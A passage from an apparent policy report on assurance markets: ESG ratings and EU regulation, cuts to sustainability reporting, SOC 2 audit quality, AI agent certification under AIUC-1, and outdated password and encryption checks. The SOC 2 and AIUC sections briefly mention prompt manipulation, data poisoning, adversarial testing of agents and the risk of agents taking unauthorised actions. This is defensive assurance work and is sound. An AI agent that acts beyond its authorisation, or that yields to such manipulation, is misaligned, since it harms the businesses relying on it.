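*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) also traced where the disagreement comes from, by sorting the raters' indicators into a common set of categories. Differences in what raters counted, as when one considers a company's lobbying and another ignores it, explained 38% of the divergence. Differences in how they measured the same thing, as when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases, explained 56%. The weight they gave to each category explained only 6%. The paper also found that a rater's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave in particular categories.

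Agreeing on weights would therefore achieve little. To make ratings agree, a rule-maker would have to decide what raters count and how they measure it. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) advise against this, although they have done much to document the problem. They argue that standardisation would "set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could learn to manipulate and raters would have no reason to improve. They also think existing scores contain some useful information, especially about share returns.

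Raters have a commercial reason to oppose a common method, and these researchers oppose one for other reasons. Rule-makers who follow the researchers' advice avoid locking in a poor test, but they leave investors with scores they cannot easily compare.

### Oversight without a common method

The International Organization of Securities Commissions, whose members are financial regulators, issued recommendations on ESG raters in November 2021. A study for the European Commission that year found that raters had conflicts of interest and that their methods were not transparent or accurate enough. Respondents to the Commission's 2022 consultation had similar concerns about transparency. No EU member state regulated raters at the time.

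Under the 2024 regulation, raters in the EU need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which also supervises them. The regulation is meant to prevent conflicts of interest. Raters must also disclose their methods and sources of information, as A&O Shearman's *EU Regulation on environmental, social and governance rating activities published* (2024) explains. A rater must tell a company before rating it for the first time. The company may ask for the data behind its score and point out factual errors, but it may not influence the method or the result.

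The regulation does not tell raters what to measure. Two raters can comply and still give the same company very different scores, though an investor can now find out more easily why they differ. The rules also do not cover several kinds of rating, including those that non-profits publish for free, those that banks and insurers use only internally, and those that exist purely for certification.

This outcome suits raters that want to keep control of their own methods, but it is weak evidence that they got it by lobbying. Lawmakers could have reached the same position from the researchers' argument, and they also put the raters under a supervisor for the first time.

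The regulation took effect on 2 July 2026. Existing medium and large raters that wanted to continue in the EU had to apply by 2 November, and small ones had to notify ESMA by the same date if they wanted to use a lighter temporary regime. Other firms may keep publishing an applicant's ratings until ESMA decides on its application, according to ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026). As of December 2026, it is therefore too early to tell whether the cost of authorisation will drive small raters out, as Peltzman's account of regulation suggests it will.

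### The market that the original directive created

The firms that verify reports had much more at stake in legislation. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which the EU adopted in 2022, covered every company that exceeded two of three thresholds: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets. It also covered smaller listed companies and some foreign ones. The Commission estimated the total at 42,500 companies. The largest listed companies, banks and insurers published their first reports in 2025, and the others were to follow in stages.

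Each company had to obtain limited assurance on its report, which means the provider makes enquiries, does some testing and states whether it found anything to suggest the report is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance, the level used in audits of accounts, takes more testing and leads to a positive opinion that the report meets the standards. The directive required the Commission to adopt standards for limited assurance by October 2026. Standards for reasonable assurance would follow by October 2028 if a study found that level feasible for companies and auditors.

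This gave accounting firms a strong reason to lobby, because it meant tens of thousands of compulsory engagements and the prospect of selling most of the same clients a more expensive one later.

### The campaign to shrink it

On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt about 80% of the companies, as part of its Omnibus I package. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) began by citing Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which had highlighted the cost of complying with EU rules. The member states' governments, through the Council, then proposed exempting more companies, and the Parliament's lead negotiator, Jörgen Warborn, suggested exempting more still.

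| Stage | Companies that must report | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original directive, 2022 | Two of: over 250 employees, over €50 million turnover, over €25 million assets; also smaller listed companies | About 42,500 covered |
| Commission proposal, February 2025 | Over 1,000 employees, and either over €50 million turnover or over €25 million assets | About 80% removed |
| Council position, June 2025 | Over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover | About 85% removed |
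| Warborn's draft, June 2025 | Over 3,000 employees and over €450 million turnover | Larger cut than the Council's |
| Final law, February 2026 | Over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover | About 85% removed; about 6,500 left |

Business associations had pushed for simpler rules. In January 2025 the European Round Table for Industry, a group of large industrial companies, complained in *Reducing the reporting burden* (2025) that the rules were so vague that companies, assurance providers and supervisors all struggled to interpret them. AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, called for urgent simplification in *The road to European competitiveness* (2025) and reported that 84% of its members considered regulation a primary barrier. BusinessEurope, the main federation of European employers, argued in April that reporting took resources away from companies' environmental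 work. Its *Omnibus I* (2025) welcomed the proposal but said that parts of it did not go far enough.

Accountancy Europe, which represents the profession's national bodies, responded to the proposal within a day. It supported simplification but regretted that investors would have less information. It also accepted the need to reconsider reasonable assurance "given today's environment" (Accountancy Europe, 2025). The profession thus gave up the more lucrative form of assurance at the start of the negotiations, perhaps because it thought it would lose anyway, or because its members were finding even limited assurance difficult.

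The profession fought harder over how many companies would have to report. Accountancy Europe's *Views on CSRD scope reduction* (2025) warned that Warborn's thresholds would leave a third of member states with fewer than ten reporting companies each. It estimated that the number in Germany would fall from 13,981 to 3,140 under the Commission's proposal and to 807 under Warborn's. Whatever the profession's motives, it was right to object to using the number of employees as the main test, because a heavy industrial company can do great environmental damage with a small workforce.

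The accountants had allies, including investors. In September 2025 a coalition called on lawmakers to preserve the core of the rules. PRI's *Omnibus initiative* (2025) counts 475 signatories: 166 service providers, 130 investors and financial institutions, 92 supporting organisations and 87 companies. Service providers were the largest group but still a minority. According to IPE, a magazine for pension investors, the association PensionsEurope agreed that reporting was too burdensome but thought the proposed cut threatened the supply of data that pension funds needed. Investors are the intended readers of sustainability reports, so there was a case for wide coverage beyond the fees of those who check them.

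### What the accountants lost and kept

The EU institutions reached agreement in December 2025, and *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) became law the following February. XBRL International's *CSRD Revisions and Digital Reporting* (2026), relaying a Commission official's account, reports that about 6,500 companies are still covered. By the Commission's original estimate, some 36,000 companies no longer have to report. ESG Today's *European Commission Adopts Finalized Corporate Sustainability Reporting Standards* puts the cut higher, at 90%.

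The new law also drops the planned move to reasonable assurance, expressly to keep companies' costs down. Limited assurance remains compulsory for companies still covered by the law, and the Commission now has until July 2027 to adopt a standard for it. The preamble says that companies complained about the work of assurance providers and that the Commission should take those complaints into account. It also says that reporting standards will be made clearer, partly so that assurance providers do not inadvertently encourage companies to report more than they need to.

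Each report will also contain less to check. The EU's advisory body on reporting standards proposed cutting the mandatory data points by 61%, and the standards the Commission adopted in July 2026 keep most of its changes. Even so, the accountants probably lost a smaller share of their expected fees than of their expected clients, because the 6,500 companies that remain are the largest.

Providers make four kinds of request, and the accountants lost on the two that mattered most to their income. They could not keep the planned number of clients, and they gave up on moving to a more thorough check. They did better on oversight, where an audit firm that wants to verify sustainability reports now needs only one suitably qualified partner, instead of having to meet the full conditions for approval as a financial auditor. Lawmakers justified this change by pointing out that fewer companies would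 need the service, so the accountants gained it partly because they had lost on client numbers.

They also obtained the promise of a common EU standard for limited assurance. Accountancy Europe's *Political compromise on sustainability omnibus proposal* (2025) welcomed the promise but regretted the cut in coverage. But the profession won this on a point where its clients, the reporting companies, agreed with it. In November 2025 BusinessEurope had asked for a common standard as soon as possible, to make the duty more manageable.

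Accountancy Europe's *Views on sustainability assurance* (2025) asked the Commission to base that standard on an international one, ISSA 5000, and to set out principles while letting providers choose their own procedures. This is some evidence against the theory that providers try to write their current methods into law. Under such a standard, providers could replace an outdated procedure without waiting for the Commission, but they could also keep using it because no rule would require them to stop.

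### The contest over who may verify

Accountants argued with their clients over how many companies should buy assurance, and with testing firms over who should sell it. The 2022 directive gave the work to auditors but let each member state admit other providers that met equivalent requirements on matters such as training, independence and discipline. *Sustainability assurance landscape after CSRD* (Sabbatucci, 2026) considers several scenarios, in which sustainability assurance could become an auditors' monopoly or a market that auditors share with others.

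The TIC Council represents companies that test, inspect and certify products and processes. Ireland consulted on whether to let firms other than auditors check sustainability reports. The Council's *Public Consultation on Member State Option to Introduce Independent Assurance Service Providers* (2024) warned that keeping the work for auditors would strengthen the "oligopoly of the audit firms" and raise prices. It argued that the Council's members already made site visits, ran laboratory tests and verified emissions, while auditors lacked this expertise. It added that a separate verifier would be more independent, because the outcome of the financial audit could not affect its judgement. According to the Council, France, Spain, Romania and Hungary had already opened the market.

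Accountants replied that one firm should be able to see how a company's sustainability problems affect its finances. In a joint statement published by IFAC (2025), the profession's global federation, the head of Accountancy Europe said statutory auditors were "well placed" to do the work. The profession asked that all providers meet equivalent standards of qualification, independence and public oversight, but it did not ask the EU to exclude other providers.

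Testing companies could even welcome the cuts in one respect, because a company that reports voluntarily can choose any verifier. SGS's *Empowering ESG reporting in a post EU Omnibus world* (2025), a marketing article from a large testing company, listed "no need to pick a financial accounting firm" among the benefits. SGS still urged companies to keep reporting. But testing firms shut out of the compulsory market in some countries had less reason than accounting firms to defend it, which made a joint campaign by the two trades less likely.

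A similar contest is under way in California. SB 253, a 2023 state law, requires companies that do business there and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions and have an outside party verify them. The verifier must have experience with emissions, professional competence and independence from the company, but does not need an accounting licence. The accountants are working with the California Air Resources Board, which implements the law, and in their briefing *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* they urge the state to build on their profession's framework and exclude providers without comparable standards and oversight. The obvious alternative is environmental and engineering firms, some of which already verify emissions for California's carbon market.

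In both places, each trade recommends a qualification it already has as proof of competence. Accountants point to their licences and disciplinary bodies, and the TIC Council points to accreditation under an international standard for verifiers. Both kinds of safeguard have value, and a regulator could require elements of each. The choice of qualification may also affect how the checking is done. Engineers can measure what comes out of a chimney, while accountants are better equipped to trace the reported figure through the company's records. If the law reserves the work for one trade, that trade's preferred method will be harder to replace.

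### Why so many clients could win

Accountants in the EU faced thousands of scattered clients, but this helped them no more than it had helped American auditors. One reason is that many clients already belonged to business associations. They had joined these for other purposes, and the associations could add sustainability reporting to their existing complaints. Olson's point about selective incentives applies to clients as well as providers.

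The clients also had more at stake than the verification fee. A company that no longer has to report saves the cost of collecting data, questioning suppliers and writing the report, as well as the cost of having it verified. When a check depends on a larger duty, repeal saves the client the cost of the whole duty, while the provider loses only its profit on the check.

This is serious evidence against the fear that assurance industries can keep any requirement they profit from. But the cut tested whether accountants could protect the size of their market. Lawmakers did not consider whether limited assurance worked, and no organization without a stake in selling it had found it outdated. For the 6,500 companies still covered, an outdated procedure could survive as easily as before.

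The check was also new. Most of the companies that the EU exempted had never bought it, so they had no relationship with a verifier, and their customers did not expect to see a certificate. Providers had hired and trained staff for the work but had not yet had years of income from it. Congress was more reluctant to exempt American companies that were already buying audits of their controls, which suggests that a check that has been compulsory for 20 years might be better defended than one in its first or second year.

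### How much was due to climate politics

Opposition to climate policy probably made the defeat heavier. In the Parliament, the Greens and the Left opposed the direction of the changes, while two groups to the right of Warborn's centre-right party supported him, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus legislative simplification package CSRD and CSDDD directives watered down*. Legislators who disliked the EU's environmental programme could vote against a large part of it by voting for less reporting. Auditors defending checks on ordinary financial accounts would not have faced this opposition.

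But the drive to cut reporting was much broader than climate policy. Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026) notes that the Commission had set a target of reducing companies' reporting obligations by 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones. BusinessEurope had proposed 68 changes in 11 policy areas. The member states' governments, which differ widely in their politics, also wanted to exempt more companies than the Commission did. American auditors lost similar disputes over internal controls, which have no connection to climate.

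In both cases, accountants lost to the argument that a check costs smaller companies too much and makes the economy less competitive. The argument worked best for companies below a size threshold. It is less useful to the few very large companies still covered, which lawmakers described in the new directive as the most able to bear the cost. The first companies to face compulsory AI audits in Illinois will also be large, so they will need a different argument, such as the danger of falling behind foreign competitors.

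The defeat may be temporary. By April 2031, and every three years after that, the Commission has to assess whether the directive is achieving its aims and whether it should again cover more companies. The accountants can then ask for wider coverage, using several years of verified reports as evidence, and they will have a smaller but established business to protect.

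## Does a standard written by its sellers fall behind? SOC 2

No general law created the market for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) reports, so lawmakers cannot shrink it as the EU shrank the market for sustainability assurance. A SOC 2 report describes the procedures and technical safeguards (controls) that a company such as a cloud provider uses to protect other businesses' data, and gives an outside accountant's opinion on them. Only certified public accountants (CPAs) may sign one. They judge the controls against criteria that their own association, the AICPA, writes, so the profession that sells the reports also decides when to update the criteria.

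Demand for SOC 2 reports comes from customers. ControlForge's *SOC 2* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says that no regulator requires the report, but that it is effectively compulsory for established software companies that sell to large American businesses. These buyers ask for it in tenders and security questionnaires. SOC reports date from 2011, and accounting firms have since built large practices on them, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy. If providers defend a check once it is standardised and profitable, they can be expected to defend SOC 2.

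### One examination from start to finish

Suppose a company sells scheduling software to hospitals, and a hospital group wants a SOC 2 report before it signs a contract. The company first decides which system the report will cover and which of five subjects it will address: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026) explains that every SOC 2 examination includes security. The company adds other subjects to suit its services and customers.

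The company then describes the system and lists its controls. The criteria state in general terms what the controls should achieve, for example that only authorised people can get into the system, and the company chooses how to achieve it. Under each criterion the AICPA lists "points of focus", matters to consider when applying it. According to *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a summary of the AICPA's 2022 guide by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, a company's controls need not address every point. The company and its auditor have to decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

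The accountant next judges whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 1 report stops there and applies to a single date. For a Type 2 report, which large buyers usually want, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often a year. If the company says it closes the accounts of departing employees within a day, the accountant might pick 25 people who left and look up when each account closed. The report contains the accountant's opinion, the company's description, the tests and any failures the accountant found. The hospital group receives a copy, but the report is not public.

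An outdated control can pass all of these steps. Suppose the company hires specialists once a year to try to break into its system, which is called penetration testing, and fixes the faults they find. The accountant reads the specialists' report, confirms the repairs and concludes that the control worked. But if the company changes its software every day, an average of six months will pass between a new flaw appearing and the next test, and attackers with AI tools may find the flaw much sooner. EY, formerly Ernst & Young, warns that a control described as yearly penetration testing with repairs "may no longer suffice".

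The accountant could already object under the existing criteria that a yearly test is too infrequent for such a company. But the yearly test can continue without anyone defending it, because the company does not want to pay for more tests, the accountant accepted the control last year, and the hospital group may read only the opinion.

### Ten years between drafts

According to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria*, the AICPA published a draft of the current criteria on 19 September 2016. It completed them in 2017 and has since changed the accompanying guidance, but by late 2026 it had not replaced the criteria.

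| Date | What the AICPA did |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Completed the Trust Services Criteria, against which accountants judge controls |
| 2018 | Issued criteria for how a company describes its system |
| October 2022 | Revised the points of focus and other guidance, and kept the 2017 and 2018 criteria |
| October 2026 | Proposed new Trust Services Criteria, with points of focus on AI |
| November 2026 | Sought comments on new criteria for describing a system |
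| 31 December 2027 | Proposed date from which the new Trust Services Criteria would apply |

According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the 2022 guidance covered practical matters such as diagrams of how data moves through a network, an inventory of hardware, prompt installation of security fixes, and the recovery of equipment from remote workers who leave. EY told companies they might have to change their controls as a result. But companies do not have to address every point of focus, so a company with older controls could argue that those controls still met the criteria.

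The October 2026 draft is more ambitious. It would merge overlapping criteria, drop unnecessary ones and add requirements in areas that need more attention, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). New points of focus cover the governance and monitoring of AI models, the management of training data, and automated decisions. They also cover prompt manipulation, in which someone words an input to make a model misbehave, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. If points of focus remain optional, a company could receive a favourable opinion without addressing every one of them.

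The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027. Accountants could adopt the new criteria early, but those who do not could keep using the old ones for some time. A one-year examination that started the day before the new criteria became mandatory would end in late December 2028, so its report, still based on the 2017 criteria, might not reach customers until 2029. In November, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported the companion proposal on system descriptions, which covers what a company must tell readers about its system. The AICPA has also proposed updates to its attestation standards, the broader rules for how accountants carry out such examinations, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*.

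Fourteen months from draft to application is not especially slow for a standard that so many companies use, but the delay before the draft was longer. Cloud computing was already common in 2017, though Tevora points out that companies now also rely on servers configured through code, automated software releases and long chains of suppliers. AI changed more abruptly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month after the AICPA revised its guidance, and the AICPA then took four years to propose points of focus for the risks such systems create.

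This delay did less harm than it would have under a standard that prescribed particular tests, because the SOC 2 criteria are worded generally. Baker Tilly explains how a company can add AI risks to its SOC 2 controls under the existing criteria, which rest on a general framework for internal control. An accountant could therefore ask before 2026 what a client's chatbot could do with customer data, but could also leave the question out. The accountants who asked the EU for principles instead of fixed procedures wanted a similar arrangement, which has the same advantage and weakness.

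### Whether anyone resisted the revision

There is no public evidence that any firm opposed the new criteria or tried to delay them. Tevora, which performs SOC 2 examinations, told clients in August not to rebuild their controls based on rumours, but it expected the standard to change and advised them to review their use of AI. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* advertises training to help clients prepare for the new criteria. EY argues for deeper testing than many companies now receive. Opponents may still come forward before the consultation closes in January.

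Audit firms have little financial reason to object to the revision. The same accountants will perform the new examination for mostly the same clients. The firms will have to train staff, but they can charge for advice on the transition and perhaps for the additional testing. The revision therefore does not show whether they would accept a change that cost them money.

Resistance also might not leave a record. The AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, which is collecting the comments, has members from the audit firms EisnerAmper, Schellman, Baker Tilly and Fortreum. Such firms can influence a draft before the public sees it. If they had preferred to leave the criteria alone in 2020 or 2023, there would have been no proposal for them to write letters against. Nothing suggests that they resisted changes, and a volunteer committee with other work could easily have caused the same delay.

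Other organisations have built on the old text. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), for example, takes 30 pages to match the elements of the 2017 criteria with a separate catalogue of security controls. Companies use such documents to reuse one control for several standards. When the criteria change, somebody has to redo the matching, and companies have to revise policies and software that refer to the old numbering. This work gives them a reason to keep the old criteria even if no provider lobbies against a change.

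### Faster and cheaper reports

In February 2026 members of the Working Group, including its chair, Sean Linton of EisnerAmper, raised a different problem. They told the Journal of Accountancy that software vendors were promising SOC 2 results in weeks or even hours, and that this put pressure on accountants to cut corners. Dozens of companies now sell tools that help clients prepare for a SOC 2 examination by connecting to their systems and collecting evidence automatically, so employees no longer have to send the accountant dozens of screenshots. Linton accepted that the technology was useful.

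Most of the vendors cannot sign the reports because they are not CPA firms. Some refer clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and advertise thousands of reports a year. An accountant who depends on a vendor for clients has to satisfy the vendor as well as the client. If the vendor has promised a report by Friday, an accountant who asks for two more weeks of evidence may receive no further referrals. The vendor therefore becomes a second party, alongside the paying client, that benefits from an easy examination.

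Terry O'Brien of Schellman, another member of the group, described reports from the same firm that differed only in the client's logo. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, which benefits clients and their customers. This may be true for a small company that could not otherwise afford a report, but easier access is less useful to a customer who wants to know whether the company's controls work.

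The people giving the warning also have a financial interest. Their firms charge for slower work, and Linton said mid-sized firms face intense pressure on fees. He feared software vendors would move into financial audits next. The AICPA is considering a SOC Quality Center, which could give participating firms a quality badge. It would help buyers if firms had to do good work to earn it, but it could also come close to reserving the market for established firms.

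The profession's own quality checks support their complaint. Accounting firms that do this kind of work undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of their engagements. In May 2026, the AICPA's Peer Review Board issued an alert to reviewers about SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures. Such engagements do not meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA has also written ethics guidance on accountants' dealings with tool vendors, including referrals and advertising. Here the profession tightened its oversight of providers, while the largest audit firms were asking the PCAOB for looser rules. Tighter SOC 2 oversight mostly burdens the largest firms' cheaper competitors.

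Peer review may come too late to stop a careless new firm. According to Lema, a company that sells security software, a firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrols. A firm that signed ten reports a week would issue about 780 in that time. Lema also warns that buyers may mistake enrolment for proof of quality.

### The allegations against Delve

The most detailed accusations concern Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. An anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused the company in an online post titled *Delve* of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and of sending them to auditors who signed without checking. Delve denied this, saying that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions and that the supposed evidence was only standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak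 Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, including the same typing error. It also says that Y Combinator, a prominent start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and that a class action followed. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* sums up the allegation as a show of compliance without substance.

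Similar wording alone would be weak evidence, because companies that start from the same template describe their controls similarly. Identical tests and results for hundreds of different businesses would be much harder to explain. But these accounts mostly repeat one anonymous source, and Oliver says he has not verified the claims. The Peer Review Board's alert is better evidence that some accountants issue reports without proper testing, though it does not establish anything about Delve.

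Testing might suffer when reports are cheap. Suppose, as an invented example, that a vendor charges $6,000 for its software and the report together, and an accountant's time costs $200 an hour. Even if the accountant received the whole $6,000, it would pay for only 30 hours to understand the company's system, judge the design of its controls, test them and write the report. In practice, some of the money would have to pay for the software.

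Hardly anyone in the chain reads SOC 2 reports, according to Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing*. A customer who read them carefully could refuse a poor one, and the supplier would have wasted its money. But if buyers ask only whether a supplier has a report, a good examination and a bad one are worth the same to the supplier, so it has every reason to choose the cheaper one. This resembles the earlier example of the lenient tester, except that here the supplier also saves on the fee.

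The evidence that SOC 2 has been diluted is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its authors have kept it rigid. New criteria would not help a hospital group whose supplier had hired an accountant who tested nothing, and vendors could quickly add the new AI points to their templates. No body without a stake in selling the report appears to have found that a properly conducted examination has stopped measuring security, although Oliver calls SOC 2 a checkbox exercise. SOC 2 is thus not yet an outdated check in the sense used here. Its history does support the critics of competition among private checkers, because competition brought better software and lower prices but also gave some sellers a reason to skip the testing.

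### A quarterly standard joins the old one

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA announced a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up behind the AI standard AIUC-1. The partners call their new certification the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Agents are AI systems that can act for a user, for example by sending messages or changing records. The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The Journal of Accountancy reports that firms are now trying it out and that the partners expect a full launch in early 2027.

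AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to insure, audit and certify AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its standard has more than 50 controls and covers risks that older certifications leave out, such as an agent taking unauthorised actions (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

Unlike a SOC 2 examination, the work includes attacks on the product itself. An accredited audit firm reviews the agent's code, settings and logs. AIUC then tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts and decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman (2026), the first accredited auditor, says its part is to collect evidence and report on it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a security organisation that contributes to the standard, AIUC repeats the attacks every quarter, while the review of operational, legal and technical controls is annual.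 KPMG (2026) announced that its agent for collecting information within organisations received a certificate in August after more than 900 technical tests.

AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that became a fully accredited assessor in November. On that schedule, AIUC would issue about 20 revisions between the AICPA's 2022 guidance and the date the AICPA's new criteria are due to apply. Frequent revision makes it less likely that a useless test will stay in force for years, but it does not establish that each new test predicts how an agent will behave for a customer.

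The partnership mainly extends the reach of SOC 2. The AICPA is revising its criteria separately, and nothing in the announced arrangement commits it to revise them more often. During 2027, the SOC 2 part of a joint certificate could still rest on the 2017 criteria while AIUC changed the other part four times. The hospital group's supplier could pass the newest tests of its AI agent and still run a penetration test on its own systems only once a year.

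This extension also fits what the AICPA wanted. In July 2025, it and its Canadian counterpart published a report on closing the "AI trust gap", which identified opportunities for accountants to lead AI assurance (Sibayan, 2025, *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap*). The AICPA had already written to the White House about third-party assurance of AI (AICPA, 2025). By the time of the partnership, BDO, Grant Thornton and other accounting firms had joined AIUC's network of auditors.

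Combining a slow-changing standard with a fast-changing one could be reasonable. The need to close a departing employee's account changes little from year to year, and rewriting that requirement every quarter would create work without making anyone safer. But tests of an AI agent may need to change whenever attackers find a new method. Accountants could maintain the stable part and leave the rest to specialists. A buyer who sees one certificate, however, may assume that both parts are equally current.

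AIUC also has conflicts of interest. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance, whereas the AICPA writes criteria and leaves the examinations to its members. If AIUC insures an agent it should have failed, it may have to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to find faults. It has less reason to find them in agents it certifies but does not insure. Zeltser, a security specialist, says the weight of an AIUC-1 certificate will depend on its structure, governance and market acceptance. The AICPA's support will probably help with acceptance, since large buyers already know SOC 2. They can also ask for AIUC-1 alone, which companies were already obtaining before the partnership.

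## When an outdated check survives, who kept it? Cybersecurity certification

Forced password changes are a clearer case of an outdated check than audits of internal controls, sustainability assurance or SOC 2 reports, which all have critics but are not known to be outdated. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sells no audits, advised against forced changes in 2017. Yet some companies that handle payment cards still have to show an assessor that they make people change their passwords every 90 days. Other parts of American cybersecurity also have outdated checks, and the public record often shows who kept them.

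### Forced password changes

Regular password changes are meant to limit how long a thief can use a stolen password. But people who expect to change a password soon tend to choose a weak one, and they often change it just by raising a number at the end. In its FAQ, NIST warned that this gives a false sense of security, since a thief who has the old password can try the same small alterations.

By 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina had measured how easily a new password could be guessed from an old one. The university made users change their passwords every three months, and the researchers obtained the old passwords of more than 7,700 closed accounts. They wrote a program to guess each password from an earlier one. With a stolen password file, the program could find 41% of the new passwords in about three seconds each. For 17% of accounts it needed fewer than five guesses,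 few enough to try on a live login page. A forced change still stops a thief who tries only the old password, and the study, which covered one university, did not count how many break-ins the changes had prevented.

In 2017 NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* advised organisations not to require regular password changes. The 2025 edition (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025) forbids scheduled changes, but requires organisations to force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. It also requires at least 15 characters when a password is the only protection, and bans common or previously stolen passwords. NIST wrote the guidelines for federal systems, and private companies may ignore them.

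Some people did not know that the advice on changing passwords had changed. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, asked NIST to use plainer language because many security professionals he had worked with still thought NIST recommended regular password changes. Auditors can also keep an old policy in force without believing in it. If a company's policy promises a password change every 90 days, the accountant in a SOC 2 examination may report a failure when employees miss the deadline, so the company enforces the policy until someone rewrites it.

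It is clearer who wrote the payment-card rule. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Card companies and banks enforce the standard by contract. Version 3.2.1 required password changes every 90 days, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Goodbye PCI DSS 3.2.1, Hello PCI DSS 4.0* notes. Version 4 kept the requirement but gave companies two ways to avoid it. According to the Council, the rule does not apply where users log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. A company that relies on passwords alone can instead analyse accounts continuously and adjust access automatically.

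The PCI Security Standards Council made the rule stricter for one group of users. Companies that handle card data on behalf of others used to have to give their customers only guidance on when to change passwords. Since 31 March 2025, these companies have had to make customers who log in with only a password change it every 90 days, unless the companies use live analysis instead. The requirement took effect almost eight years after NIST advised against regular forced password changes.

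The council's stated objective, which WithPCI reproduces, is to stop anyone from using a stolen password indefinitely when the theft has gone unnoticed. NIST's rule leaves this gap because it forces a change only when there is evidence of a theft. But a thief may do plenty of damage in 90 days, and the North Carolina results suggest that many thieves could guess the next password anyway.

The rule may do more good by annoying people into adopting something better. Maiden, a PCI assessor, presents the customer requirement as a push toward multi-factor login. SecurityMetrics, which sells compliance services, describes it in *A Guide to New Requirements in PCI DSS 4.0.1* as better "password hygiene". A company can also take the easier option of keeping its old 90-day cycle, as gerardopapyri.pages.dev's *On PCI DSS v4 and Passwords* complains.

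Both firms were explaining a rule that the council had already made, and there is no public sign that assessors campaigned for it. Assessors also had almost no money at stake. If an assessor charges $200 an hour and spends half an hour on password settings, dropping the rule would take at most $100 off the bill for a job that covers hundreds of other requirements. Assessment firms advise the council through a standing group, so they could have supported the rule in private, but they seem to have had little reason to.

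There is less evidence about insurers. Since about 2020, many cyber insurers have pressed customers to adopt multi-factor login, which also removes the PCI requirement. Some insurance questionnaires may still ask about regular password changes, but it is unclear how many do or whether the answer affects the price.

### Encryption modules and FIPS 140

Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use products that meet Federal Information Processing Standard 140, or FIPS 140. The standard applies to the cryptographic module, the part of a product that does the encrypting, which may be a chip, a device or a piece of software. A company therefore needs a certificate to sell these products to agencies.

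The company hires an accredited private laboratory to test the module. According to NIST, the laboratory then submits its documents with a signed letter recommending validation. NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the evidence, send the laboratory questions and decide whether to issue a certificate. The laboratory works for the company under the client-pays model, but any careless work still has to pass this government review.

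That second reading has been slow. NIST's reviewers used to work through hundreds of pages of documents by hand. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the 30 most recent validations took an average of 348 days. It also reports that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, even though the NIST laboratory that runs the programme had lost about 89 employees in a year. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process, including preparation and laboratory work, takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost a company more than $200,000.

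sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Intel module spent at least 341 days on NIST's *Modules In Process List*, 250 of them waiting for a review to begin. More recently, the delays seem to have moved to a later stage. The list for 30 November 2026 contained 181 modules and gave details of 172. Only 13 of these were waiting for a review to begin, and nine of the 13 had reached that stage within the previous five weeks. About 50 were waiting for a laboratory to answer the reviewers' comments.

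The queue also kept an old edition of the standard in use longer. NIST issued FIPS 140-2 in 2001 and began validating modules against its successor, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020. NIST says it stopped accepting most new submissions under the old edition in April 2022 but let agencies keep relying on existing certificates until 21 September 2026. Since then, agencies have been allowed to use the old modules only in existing systems.

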